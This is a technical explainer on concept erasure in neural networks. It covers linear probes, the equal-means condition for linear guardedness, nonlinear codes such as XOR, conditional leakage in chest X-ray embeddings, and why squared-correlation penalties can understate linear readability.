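# Penalising linear decodability: what happens when a network is trained to hide a concept from linear probes

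## What does it mean to hide a concept from linear readout, and why would anyone do it?

Given an input, each layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers called an activation. A concept is a labelled property of the input, such as whether a sentence names a country. It is linearly decodable at a layer when some weighted sum of the numbers in that layer's activation predicts it well. Researchers rely heavily on linear decodability because weighted sums take little compute to fit and are easy to interpret. Some also try to remove it, either by adding a term to the training objective that penalises any linear trace of the concept (an anti-linear objective) or by editing the activations directly. Afterwards, the concept may be gone from the layer, or it may remain in a form that no weighted sum can recover, and a linear test cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

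### Probes, AUC and interventions

We write h for the activation of one layer on one input, and z for the concept, with z = 1 when the sentence names a country and z = 0 otherwise. In a real network h has hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to explain most of the ideas here.

A probe is a separate small model that a researcher trains on pairs of h and z without changing the network. A linear probe computes a score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b and predicts the concept when the score passes a threshold. A nonlinear probe can also combine the entries of h in other ways. It might be a small neural network, or a quadratic model with terms such as h₁² and h₁h₂.

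The usual measure of a probe is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the chance that a randomly drawn positive example gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, with a tie counting as half. If two positives score 3 and 1 and two negatives score 2 and 0, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC needs no threshold and does not depend on how common the concept is.

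An accurate probe shows that the concept can be extracted from h, but not that the network uses it. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which a researcher edits h partway through a forward pass and runs the remaining layers on the edited version. If changing only the layer's representation of the concept, from "country" to "no country", changes the output accordingly, the model uses the concept at that layer.

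### Two codes that defeat every linear probe

The smallest example is XOR (exclusive or) on four equally likely points. The concept is present when the two entries of h have opposite signs.

| h₁ | h₂ | z | h₁h₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe scores the two positives b + (w₁ − w₂) and b − (w₁ − w₂), and the two negatives b + (w₁ + w₂) and b − (w₁ + w₂). Each class's scores are therefore symmetric around b, whatever the weights are. If the positives' scores are further from b, one positive scores above both negatives and the other scores below both, so a positive outscores a negative in two of the four pairs. The count is the same if the negatives' scores are further from b, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 for every linear probe.

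(Accuracy is a worse guide here. The score h₁ − h₂ with a threshold of 1 puts three of the four points on the correct side, which is 75% accuracy from a probe whose ranking is pure chance.)

The product h₁h₂ separates the positives from the negatives, so a quadratic probe is perfect. An ordinary network layer can also separate them with two ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and output zero otherwise. The sum ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁) equals 2 on both positives and 0 on both negatives. The next layer can therefore make the hidden concept linearly decodable again.

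The other standard example is a disc inside a ring. The positive examples evenly fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and the negative examples are spread evenly around a circle of radius 2. Along any direction in the plane, both classes are symmetric around zero, so every linear score again has an AUC of 0.5. The squared radius h₁² + h₂² is at most 1 for the disc and exactly 4 for the ring, so a cut at 2.5 separates them without error. The disc and the ring have the same mean, as do the two XOR classes. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the class means are equal.

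### Do networks store concepts linearly in the first place?

An anti-linear objective is worth studying if networks often use linear codes, and much interpretability research assumes that they usually do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this linear representation hypothesis as the claim that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, that the projection of h onto that direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding the direction to h can influence behaviour correspondingly. The strong version covers all concepts, while the weak version covers only some. The success of linear probes across many models and concepts supports the weak version, as does researchers' ability to steer language models by adding single directions. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that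 holds in some settings.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) includes periodic concepts, such as the days of the week, among the exceptions to the hypothesis. Language models arrange the days in a circle, which doesn't fit the picture of one direction per concept. A linear probe can still identify Monday, because a straight line can separate it from the other six points. "Linear" can therefore mean either that a concept is represented along one direction or that a linear probe can read it, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the two in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*.

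They use "linear representation" to describe how features are encoded. Each feature i has a value zᵢ and a vector aᵢ, and the activation is the sum h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ. They use "linear accessibility" to describe how features are read out: each feature has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with h is within a small error of zᵢ. The first property does not guarantee the second. Suppose two neurons encode three features with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only one feature is on at a time, at any strength up to 1. The third feature at half strength produces (0.5, 0.5), which is midway between the activations for the first and second features at full strength. A linear probe's score at a midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends, so no linear probe can score this point above both. A nonlinear readout can still recover the third feature, because its strength exactly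 equals the smaller of h₁ and h₂.

Garg and colleagues compare how many neurons a layer needs to represent m features under linear and nonlinear decoding. Suppose at most k of the features are active on any input. With nonlinear decoding, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons suffice. Linear decoding requires at least the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), and the order of k² log m suffices. The number needed for linear decoding grows roughly with k² rather than k, so a layer with few neurons could represent more features by using a code that linear probes cannot read.

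Their framework also shows that the vector a feature adds to the activation can differ from the vector that reads the feature. If "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1), then the probe that isolates "cat" is (1, −1), because its dot product with "happy" is zero. Deleting the probe's direction is therefore a different edit from deleting the direction the concept adds to the activation.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can learn a nonlinear code without being trained to. Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time into a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Networks with 1,024 neurons kept each position in its own linear subspace, and swapping the contents of that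 subspace swapped the token in the output with 100% accuracy. In networks with 64 neurons, the same intervention worked 0% of the time, although those networks repeated 97% of sequences perfectly. These smaller networks stored position as magnitude. Adding the difference between two learned token vectors, scaled by a factor that depends on position, changed the chosen token with 87% accuracy.

A toy version shows why this counts as nonlinear. Let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and add the first token at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1. When the second token is A, h₁ is 0.1 or 1.1. When it is B, h₁ is 0 or 1. These values interleave, so no single threshold on h₁ separates A from B, and h₂ adds nothing because it is always 1.1 − h₁. The network can still decode the state by emitting the dominant token, subtracting it and reading what remains. Linear probes failed to read the whole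 sequence at once from the small networks, and so did small neural networks trained as probes, which shows that nonlinear probes can also miss information that is present. Csordás and colleagues found the pure magnitude code only in their smallest networks and did not test transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their result refutes the strong hypothesis but doesn't show that such codes are common.

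### Reasons to push a concept out of linear reach

One motive is fairness and privacy. A hospital may want to share embeddings (activations that stand in for the raw images) of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The same embeddings can reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, and hence a history of invasive treatment. He and colleagues study this case and note that an attacker can still try nonlinear probes when the embeddings are protected only against linear ones. If the chest tube is still encoded nonlinearly, the hospital would be leaking private information.

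Erasing a concept can also test whether a model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The researchers removed every direction from which a linear classifier could predict a given grammatical property, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Removing coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A linear probe found markers for the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing them left word prediction at 94.2%, marginally above the 94.0% before. BERT's representation therefore held the phrase markers, but BERT didn't need them to predict words. However, if a nonlinear code for a concept survives the edit and nonlinear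 layers follow, those layers could still use the concept, so unchanged behaviour wouldn't show that the model can do without it.

People who build interpretability tools may want a hidden concept as a test case, because a tool that finds linear features needs to be tested on a representation that is known and not linear. *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, from BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, supplied a small network that predicts eight properties of short texts. At one layer, the network represents seven of them linearly and one some other way. Contestants had to find the odd one and describe its geometry. It was "country", and *Solving the BlueDot puzzle*, a contestant's write-up, identifies the code as an XOR with "food". The final task was to train a network with an even stranger representation, which meant deliberately forcing a concept out of its linear form.

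The most recent motive is to control what a model learns in training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish "do not express this concept" from "do not rely on this concept" as instructions a developer might want to build into training. Under the second, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender as long as its score does not depend on gender. Lowering the linear decodability of gender is a crude way to attempt this. It guarantees independence only if everything downstream is linear, and it can disable the probe that would have shown the developer what the model represents.

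### What a forced nonlinear code has to satisfy

These motives pull in opposite directions. The hospital wants the concept gone and the puzzle-maker wants it present but awkward to find. Anyone who claims to have forced a concept into a nonlinear code has to establish three conditions:

1. Every linear probe fails, including a refitted probe that someone trains from scratch on the final activations.
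2. A nonlinear probe succeeds.
3. The model uses the nonlinear code.

The second condition rules out erasure, but it is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. The forum post *Linear vs non-linear probes for interpretability* argues that the more expressive the probe, the more a positive result reflects the probe and the less it reflects the model. A large enough probe may compute the concept from information that the network never combines. The third condition is therefore needed, and only an intervention can check it. In the XOR code, flipping the sign of h₂ turns a positive point into a negative one. In the disc and ring, stretching an activation from radius 1 to radius 2 does the same without changing its direction. If the output changes to match such edits, the network is using the code.

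A network can encode a concept in a nonlinear shape but barely use that shape. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature*, an entry for the last puzzle task, first trained "country" into two nested spherical shells within three neurons. A probe for the shells reached an AUC of 0.9998, but replacing "no country" positions with "country" positions moved the network's country score by only 0.02. A linear probe on the full layer also had an AUC of 0.9998, and the network was evidently using information about the concept from elsewhere in the layer. After further training with anti-linear terms and terms that rewarded a response to the shells, the same replacement moved the score by 3.08.

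Anti-linear terms alone would not have secured that. The generic objective is

total loss = task loss + λ × (linear decodability of the concept),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nothing in it mentions a nonlinear probe or the use of a code. Training can lower the second term by erasing the concept completely, and if the main task has no need of the concept, erasure costs nothing. If the task does need it, a compromise is more likely, because a finite λ trades a little decodability against a little task performance. The result is a linear residual. In the spherical-shell network the linear probe fell to an AUC of 0.57, close to chance but not at it. Since the network still predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.9995, a weighted sum of that layer could not have been doing the job alone.

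The concept can also stay readable at another layer. The network may represent it linearly in an earlier layer and finish the computations that depend on it before the penalised layer, or it may carry the concept around that layer through a bypass connection. In a plain chain of layers with no bypass, a later layer cannot restore lost information, so a concept that reappears downstream must still have been present in the layers between. Fel and colleagues saw a concept reappear in an image model after they applied a linear eraser at layer 9. Directly after the eraser, a refitted linear probe for the image background scored 0.59, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could read the background again.

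## What must be true of the activations for every linear probe to fail?

*LEACE* proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the classes have equal mean activations. Equal means do not guarantee that every linear probe's accuracy is at chance.

### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor's score is s = w·h + b, where w·h is the dot product of the weights and the activation. A loss L(s, z) measures how bad the score s is when the true label is z. The log loss, which logistic regression minimises, is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a positive example and ln(1 + eˢ) for a negative one. It is convex in s, which means the loss at the average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and the hinge loss used in support vector machines are also convex.

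When w is zero, the predictor gives every input the same score, regardless of h. The trivially attainable loss is the lowest expected loss that such a constant predictor can reach. For the log loss and a concept present in half of the inputs, it is ln 2, or about 0.693. The activations linearly guard the concept if, for every convex loss, no choice of w and b gives an expected loss below the trivially attainable one. The term comes from *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022), whose main definition uses only the log loss.

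### The proof

Let p be the share of inputs that have the concept, μ₁ their mean activation, and μ₀ the mean activation of the rest. The claim is that h linearly guards z if and only if μ₁ = μ₀.

Suppose first that the means are equal, and take any linear predictor and any convex loss.

1. Among the positives, the average loss is at least the loss at their average score. This is Jensen's inequality, and it follows from convexity.
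2. Because the predictor is linear, the positives' average score is w·μ₁ + b.
3. By the same reasoning, the negatives' average loss is at least the loss at w·μ₀ + b.
4. Since μ₁ = μ₀, both average scores are the same number c. The predictor's expected loss is therefore at least that of a constant predictor that always outputs c, which is no lower than the trivially attainable loss.

Only step 2 requires the probe to be linear. A quadratic probe's average score also depends on how the activations spread around their mean, so the argument doesn't cover quadratic probes.

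For the other direction, it is enough to show that when the means differ, some linear predictor beats every constant under one convex loss. The log loss will do. Its best constant predictor gives every input the probability p. The derivative of the log loss with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus z, so the derivative of the expected loss with respect to w, at w = 0, is

E[(p − z)h] = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

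If the class means μ₀ and μ₁ differ, moving the probe's weights w slightly from zero in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ brings the loss below the trivially attainable loss. A guarded concept must therefore have equal class means. *LEACE* extends the argument to concepts with more than two classes, where all the class means must be equal.

The covariance version takes one more line. For coordinate i,

Cov(hᵢ, z) = E[hᵢz] − E[hᵢ]E[z] = p(1 − p)(μ₁ᵢ − μ₀ᵢ),

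which is zero exactly when the two means agree in that coordinate. A researcher can therefore check a condition on infinitely many probes by subtracting one average vector from another. *MidSteer* (2026), a framework for steering generative models, relies on the squared-error version of this equivalence and treats erasure as a problem of controlling covariance.

The proof requires z to be a class label. For a concept with graded values, zero covariance guarantees failure only under squared error. Suppose that sentiment z is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that h = z², the strength of the sentiment without its sign. The covariance is zero, and no linear predictor of z has a lower squared error than the constant 0. But another convex loss trains the probe to predict a ceiling that z exceeds at most 10% of the time. Under that loss, the best constant ceiling is 1, and h is a better one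 because it drops to 0 when the sentiment is neutral. If the three values are coded as separate classes, the class means of h are 1, 0 and 1, so the covariance between h and the class labels is not zero.

### Equal means do not imply chance accuracy

Accuracy is not a convex loss, and a concept can be linearly guarded while a linear probe classifies most inputs correctly. Let half of the inputs have the concept, and let h be a single number:

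| | Usual value (probability 3/4) | Rare value (probability 1/4) | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept present | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Concept absent | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The means are equal, so h linearly guards z. Yet the rule "predict the concept when h is below 0" is right for every usual value, which is 75% of the time. (A nonlinear probe can be perfect, because each of the four values occurs in only one class.)

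The rule is 75% accurate but doesn't beat a constant guess on either loss, because its mistakes are large. With the score −h, the log loss is 0.313 on the usual values and 3.049 on the rare ones, for an average of 0.997. A constant guess gets 0.693. Shrinking the score to −0.1h reduces the average to 0.697, which is still worse than the constant. A logistic probe fitted to these data therefore ends with a weight of zero and ignores h, while someone who tries thresholds directly finds the 75% accurate rule. Under the hinge loss, the score −h ties with the best constant at exactly 1, so a support vector machine without regularisation could arrive at the accurate rule even though the concept is guarded.

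Equal means don't guarantee an AUC of 0.5 either. In this example the score −h has an AUC of 9/16, or about 0.56. Conversely, if h is always 0 without the concept and equally likely to be −1 or 3 with it, every linear score has an AUC of 0.5 although the means are 0 and 1. He and colleagues point out that a logistic probe trained to its optimum on guarded data outputs the same score for every input, so its AUC on those data is exactly 0.5, even if other linear scores rank the classes better than chance.

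Requiring every linear rule to have chance accuracy is a much stronger condition. With balanced classes, a rule that predicts the concept when w·h exceeds t has an accuracy of one half plus half the difference between the two classes' probabilities of exceeding t. If no such rule beats 50%, that difference is zero for every w and t, so the two classes have the same distribution along every direction. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, their full distributions are then also the same, and h contains no information about z. Therefore, if a balanced concept is encoded nonlinearly, at least one linear rule can still predict it better than chance, though the advantage may be tiny. For the disc and the ring, the rule "negative if h₁ is above 1" is right 67% of the time.

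Claims that a concept has been hidden therefore need to state their criterion. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish between zero covariance in a sample, the failure of one fitted probe, the failure of every linear classifier, and full statistical independence in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. The theory in *Obstructing Classification via Projection* (2021) uses a weaker criterion than any linear-guardedness result. Its projections remove strict linear separability, which means that no flat boundary puts every positive example on one side and every negative example on the other. A concept can meet this criterion even if a linear probe still predicts it with 99% accuracy.

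### What a later classifier can recover

Suppose a developer guards a layer against gender, then fits a linear classifier for another task, such as sentiment, on the guarded activations. Ravfogel and colleagues ask whether this classifier's output labels can reveal gender. They measure guardedness by how far the best log-linear model (a logistic regression, or a softmax for several classes) can reduce the log loss below that of a constant guess. If the reduction is less than some small ε, the activations are ε-guarded.

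If no thresholded linear probe can predict gender from the activations h, then gender cannot be predicted from the second classifier's sentiment label either, as long as that classifier has only two possible outputs. The classifier outputs "positive" when a linear score of h passes a threshold. The only informative ways to guess gender from that output are to guess one gender for "positive" and the other for "negative", or the reverse. Both guesses are thresholded linear functions of h.

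Ravfogel and colleagues' theorem requires the concept to be guarded against thresholded probes, and equal means do not guarantee this. These probes are log-linear models that may output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, depending on the side of the threshold. In the 75% example, such a probe can give the concept a probability of 3/4 when h is below 0 and 1/4 otherwise. Its log loss is 0.562, well below the 0.693 from always predicting 1/2. Capping the probabilities removes the heavy penalty on the rare values, so a binary classifier that thresholds h at 0 leaks the concept.

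An accuracy-based version of the result avoids this difficulty. If the two genders are equally common and no linear probe beats 50% accuracy by more than ε, the probability that any binary linear classifier outputs "positive" differs between the genders by at most 2ε. In the 75% example, ε is 25 percentage points and h is below 0 with probability 75% in one class and 25% in the other, so the difference is exactly 2ε.

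The composition argument fails when there are more than two outputs. Suppose a softmax classifier assigns one of four labels to the XOR points, with one weight vector pointing into each quadrant. Each label's score is a linear function of h and has the same mean with and without the concept. But the label with the highest score, which the classifier outputs, identifies the quadrant. Two quadrants contain only positives and the other two only negatives, so the label determines the concept exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues prove the same result whenever several flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain a single class.

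This undercuts an argument that earlier work on erasure relied on, including Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing of BERT, that a language model's final layer cannot recover what a linear eraser has removed because the layer is linear. Although the layer's scores are linear, choosing the most probable word from thousands is a nonlinear operation.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's representations of short biographies, after erasing gender with a projection trained against a log-linear probe. Classifiers that distinguished one profession from another leaked little about gender. They then trained softmax classifiers to choose labels that would leak as much as possible, and with four to eight labels these recovered gender perfectly. This shows that such labellings exist, but not that ordinary training would find them.

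*LEACE* includes a test closer to ordinary use, in which a classifier predicts people's professions from BERT embeddings. The test measures how much the rate of correct identification differs between men and women in the same profession. Erasing gender from the embeddings reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the embeddings with gender erased raised accuracy slightly and brought the gap back up to 0.158.

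### Guarded overall, readable within a group

Linear guardedness prevents a linear probe from distinguishing men from women across the whole dataset, but not necessarily among people who share a profession. In the XOR code, when h₂ is +1, the concept is present exactly when h₁ is −1, so a linear probe can be perfect on that half of the data. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, which occurs when the activations reveal something about the concept beyond what another label, such as a diagnosis, already reveals. It can occur even when the activations are fully independent of the concept. If a task label and a concept are independent fair coin flips and the activation stores only whether they match, the activation alone reveals nothing about the concept, but the activation and task label together determine it.

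When the task and the concept are associated, He and colleagues prove that some conditional leakage is unavoidable unless the activations lose their linear information about the task. Their hospital data show why. About 88% of the patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Consider a linear score whose mean is one point higher for collapsed lungs than for healthy ones, both among patients with a tube and among patients without. If the score depended only on the diagnosis, the tube group would average 0.77 points more than the other group. Linear guardedness requires equal averages, so patients with a tube must score 0.77 points lower than patients without one who have the same diagnosis. That offset reveals the tube to anyone who knows the diagnosis. (The score could instead separate the diagnoses by different amounts in the two groups, but this also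 produces a difference at a fixed diagnosis.)

He and colleagues measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays, using embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on such X-rays. They applied the eraser from *LEACE*, which makes the class means equal with the smallest possible edit. A linear probe on the fitting data then had an AUC of exactly 0.5. Among new patients with the same diagnosis, a logistic regression still detected the tube with an AUC of 0.606, down from 0.822 before erasure. The better of a logistic regression and a small neural network reached 0.771, down from 0.870. The usual audit would have missed this because, without the diagnosis, the best attack on the erased embeddings scored 0.804. The diagnosis alone gives 0.886, so the embeddings appeared to add nothing.

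Part of the 0.606 comes from error in estimating the means. To isolate the rest, He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same embeddings they then attacked. The logistic regression's AUC fell to 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. An eraser that equalises the means within each diagnosis instead of overall lowered these to 0.502 and 0.483, which is chance, but it gives up overall guardedness. The linear part of the leak is therefore real but modest in this dataset, and most of the leak is nonlinear information that no linear guarantee covers.

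A cruder way of equalising the means made the tube easier to detect. It subtracts the average difference between the tube and no-tube groups from the embeddings of patients with a tube. Most of these patients also have a collapsed lung, so much of that difference reflects the diagnosis. Subtracting it shifts them away from other patients with the same diagnosis. A neural network's AUC within diagnoses rose from 0.877 on the raw RAD-DINO embeddings to 0.944.

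Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found much larger linear leaks on four other datasets. They trained one linear probe for the concept within each task class and scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. After erasure, linear probes for the concept over the whole dataset scored below 10. The probes within task classes did far better:

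| Dataset | Task | Concept | Before erasure | After erasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Land or water background | 85.7 | 72.4 |
| Bias in Bios | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 98.6 | 95.1 |
| Dial Mention | Whether a tweet mentioned a user | Dialect | 61.8 | 38.1 |
| Jigsaw | Toxic comment or not | Mentions gender or sexual orientation | 51.9 | 33.4 |

The task and concept labels were strongly associated in all four training sets, agreeing on 88% to 95% of examples. The design of the probes probably matters too. He and colleagues gave their logistic regression the diagnosis as one extra input, so it had to use the same direction in h for both diagnoses. On the XOR points, a probe of that kind learns nothing even with h₂ as the extra input, because the direction that indicates the concept reverses between h₂ = +1 and h₂ = −1. Separate probes, such as those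 of Pont and Garth, can use a different direction in each group, so a test for conditional leakage should use a separate probe for each group.

### From the fitting data to new data

An eraser equalises the means of the examples used to fit it. The true means differ slightly from those sample means, so a probe refitted on new data can find a small linear residual.

He and colleagues estimate its size. Rescale the activations so that they vary by one unit in every direction within each class, and let d be the number of dimensions and n the number of fitting examples. The estimated difference between the class means is off by a random amount in each coordinate, with a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). The eraser deletes the estimated direction and leaves the error in the other d − 1 directions. The squared distance between the true means after erasure is then about

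(d − 1) / (np(1 − p)).

This does not depend on how strongly the activations originally encoded the concept, as long as that signal was large compared with the error. If both classes are bell-shaped, a probe aligned with the leftover direction would have an AUC of Φ(√((d − 1)/(2np(1 − p)))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A real probe has to estimate that direction from its own data, so it will usually do worse.

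For embeddings with 768 dimensions and a balanced concept, the formula gives 0.65 with 10,000 fitting examples and 0.55 with 100,000. The measured values are similar. On photographs of faces, with about 93,000 fitting images and 85 pairs of attributes, the linear probes that He and colleagues refitted averaged 0.538 to 0.554 on new people, depending on the image model. Small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903 on the same erased embeddings, so sampling error accounted for little of what remained readable.

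Rare concepts are harder to hide because there are few positive examples for estimating their mean. With 100,000 examples, 1% of them positive, the same formula gives an AUC of 0.73.

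## What does a squared-correlation penalty achieve, and how can it be low while the concept stays readable?

If the two classes have equal mean activations, the concept is linearly guarded, and a developer can train a network directly towards equal means. The simplest method penalises the squared correlation between the concept and each channel (entry) of the activation. The class means are equal when this penalty is exactly zero, but a linear probe may still predict the concept perfectly when the penalty is small.

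### The penalty and its guarantee at zero

Let rⱼ be the Pearson correlation between channel hⱼ and the label z, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. For a layer with d channels, the penalty is

P = (r₁² + r₂² + … + r_d²) / d,

and the network trains on the task loss plus λP. Each training step computes the correlations on a minibatch, a small random sample of the training data, and adjusts the weights to lower the total loss. Squaring prevents positive and negative correlations from cancelling out. Because of the division by standard deviations, multiplying a channel by a constant doesn't change the penalty.

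P is computed from each channel's correlation with z separately, but when P = 0, every weighted sum of the channels is also uncorrelated with z. This is because the sum's covariance with z is the same weighted sum of the channels' covariances with z, which are all zero. The penalty does not prevent nonlinear codes such as the XOR, where P is already zero.

### A small penalty and a perfect probe

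In practice, training ends with P small but not zero. To see what a small P allows, we can compare it with R², the share of the label's variance that the best linear probe explains. R² ranges from 0, when the probe does no better than predicting a constant, to 1, when it predicts the label exactly.

Rescale the label and every channel to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let r be the column of channel correlations r₁, …, r_d, and let C be the matrix of correlations between the channels themselves. A prime turns a column into a row. The mean squared error of a probe with weights w is then

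E[(z − w'h)²] = 1 − 2w'r + w'Cw.

Its gradient is zero when Cw = r, so the best weights are w = C⁻¹r. Putting these back into the formula gives an error of 1 − r'C⁻¹r, and therefore

R² = r'C⁻¹r.

The penalty P is r'r/d. It differs from R² because it divides by the number of channels and because it ignores the correlations between them. R² is never below P, since the best probe does at least as well as any single channel. It can be far above P:

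| Layer | P | R² of the best linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 identical channels, each with correlation 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 64 uncorrelated channels, each with correlation 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 64 uncorrelated channels, one with correlation 0.8 and the rest with 0 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| h₁ = n + 0.05z and h₂ = n | 0.00125 | 1 |
| The same two channels, replaced by their difference and their sum | 0.5 | 1 |

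When the channels are uncorrelated, C is the identity matrix and R² is d × P. If each of 64 channels has a correlation of 0.1, R² is 64 × 0.01 = 0.64. If both classes are bell-shaped with the same spread, each channel alone has an AUC of 0.56, while the best weighted sum has an AUC of 0.97 because it combines 64 weak signals. P is also 0.01 when one channel has a correlation of 0.8 and the rest have zero, so a low average doesn't rule out a highly readable channel. Penalising the sum of the squared correlations instead of the average would fix this. The average becomes more misleading as layers get wider. With 4,096 uncorrelated channels, a linear probe can be perfect when P is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024.

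The sum doesn't help in the two-channel example, where h₁ = 0.05z + n and h₂ = n. Here z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and n is independent noise with variance 1. The squared correlation with z is 0.0025/1.0025, or about 0.0025, for h₁ and zero for h₂, so P is about 0.00125. The noise hides the label in each channel separately, but a probe that subtracts h₂ from h₁ cancels it and gets 0.05z, which gives the label exactly. Replacing 0.05 with a smaller nonzero number can make P arbitrarily small while R² stays at 1.

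The last row of the table contains the same information in a different basis. A network could start with the difference and the sum as its two channels, which gives a penalty of 0.5, and then lower the penalty to 0.00125 with an invertible linear map that the next layer can undo.

A careless audit would also miss the two-channel code, because the exact readout needs weights of 20 and −20 and many probes penalise large weights. Suppose n is normally distributed and a researcher fits a ridge regression, which minimises the mean squared error plus α times the sum of the squared weights. The fitted score has an AUC of only 0.56 with α = 1, but essentially 1 with α = 0.01.

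### Penalising R² itself

Both problems disappear if the training loss penalises r'C⁻¹r instead of P. Researchers usually describe this quantity in terms of whitening, a linear transformation that makes the channels uncorrelated with variance 1. Multiplying the rescaled activations by C^(−1/2) whitens them. Their covariances with the label are then the entries of C^(−1/2)r, and the squares of those entries add up to r'C⁻¹r. In the two-channel example this whitened penalty is 1, and no invertible linear map of the channels can lower it. A value of 0.01 means that no weighted sum of the channels explains more than 1% of the label's variance. The whitened penalty is zero exactly when P is, so it doesn't stop the network from encoding the concept nonlinearly either.

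Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, use the same whitened covariance for the opposite purpose. They linearly transform a model's representation so that each dimension tracks one observed variable as closely as possible. For a single variable, the strongest correlation any such dimension can have with it is the square root of r'C⁻¹r.

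Another option is to make the channels uncorrelated, so that the plain sum of squared correlations equals R². *Forced to Learn* (2017) describes one such penalty, DeCov, which lowers the covariances between a layer's hidden units without using a label. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimating Autoencoder (IDEA) Using CancelOut Layer and a Projected Loss* (2025) describes a method for estimating how many dimensions a dataset needs, which pushes the Pearson correlations between its latent variables towards zero. Neither penalty hides a concept by itself. Adding a penalty of this kind to the sum of squared correlations would remove the difference between that sum and R² that shared noise causes, provided that training brought the correlations between channels, which start at 0.999 in the two-channel example, close enough to zero.

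### Noise from small batches

Even when a channel is independent of the label, their correlation in a minibatch is rarely zero. In a batch of n examples, the squared correlation between the channel and a randomly ordered label averages 1/(n − 1). This is because the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the list of channel values and the list of labels after subtracting each list's mean, which leaves n − 1 dimensions. The squared cosines between a fixed list and n − 1 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/(n − 1), and a randomly ordered label gives the same average.

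For a batch of 64, this is 0.016. A layer with no information about the concept would therefore show a higher penalty, on average, than the true P of 0.01 in the layer of 64 uncorrelated channels. That layer would show about 0.026 on the same batches. The two-channel example is harder to detect because its excess over the noise is so small that a developer would have to average around 300 batches before the excess equalled its standard error.

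This noise has the same average for every channel that is independent of the label, so it doesn't favour one code over another. But it makes individual gradient steps less reliable and the penalty's value during training a poor measure of success. To measure success, a developer should compute the correlations on a large held-out sample.

Sampling noise inflates the whitened penalty much more. For an independent label, its average on a batch is d/(n − 1), because the best probe can fit noise along d directions at once. Once d reaches n − 1, a probe can fit any labels exactly, so the batch R² is 1 whatever the network has learned. This happens with 64 channels and a batch of 64, for example. Larger batches help, as does estimating C from many batches. A developer can also add a small constant to the diagonal of C before inverting it, but this partly brings back the problem of a low penalty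 when the concept is still readable. With 0.01 added, the whitened penalty in the two-channel example falls from 1 to 0.11.

### How much weight to give the penalty

The derivative of rⱼ² is 2rⱼ, so the penalty's pull on a channel fades as the correlation shrinks. Suppose the task loss falls by g for each unit of correlation in a channel. The total loss is lowest where the two pulls balance, at

rⱼ = gd / (2λ).

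Doubling λ halves the remaining correlation but never brings it to zero. With 64 channels and λ = 1, a g of about 0.003 is enough to hold every channel at a correlation of 0.1, which gives an R² of 0.64 if the channels are uncorrelated with each other. Wider layers need a proportionally larger λ, because averaging divides each channel's penalty by the number of channels, d.

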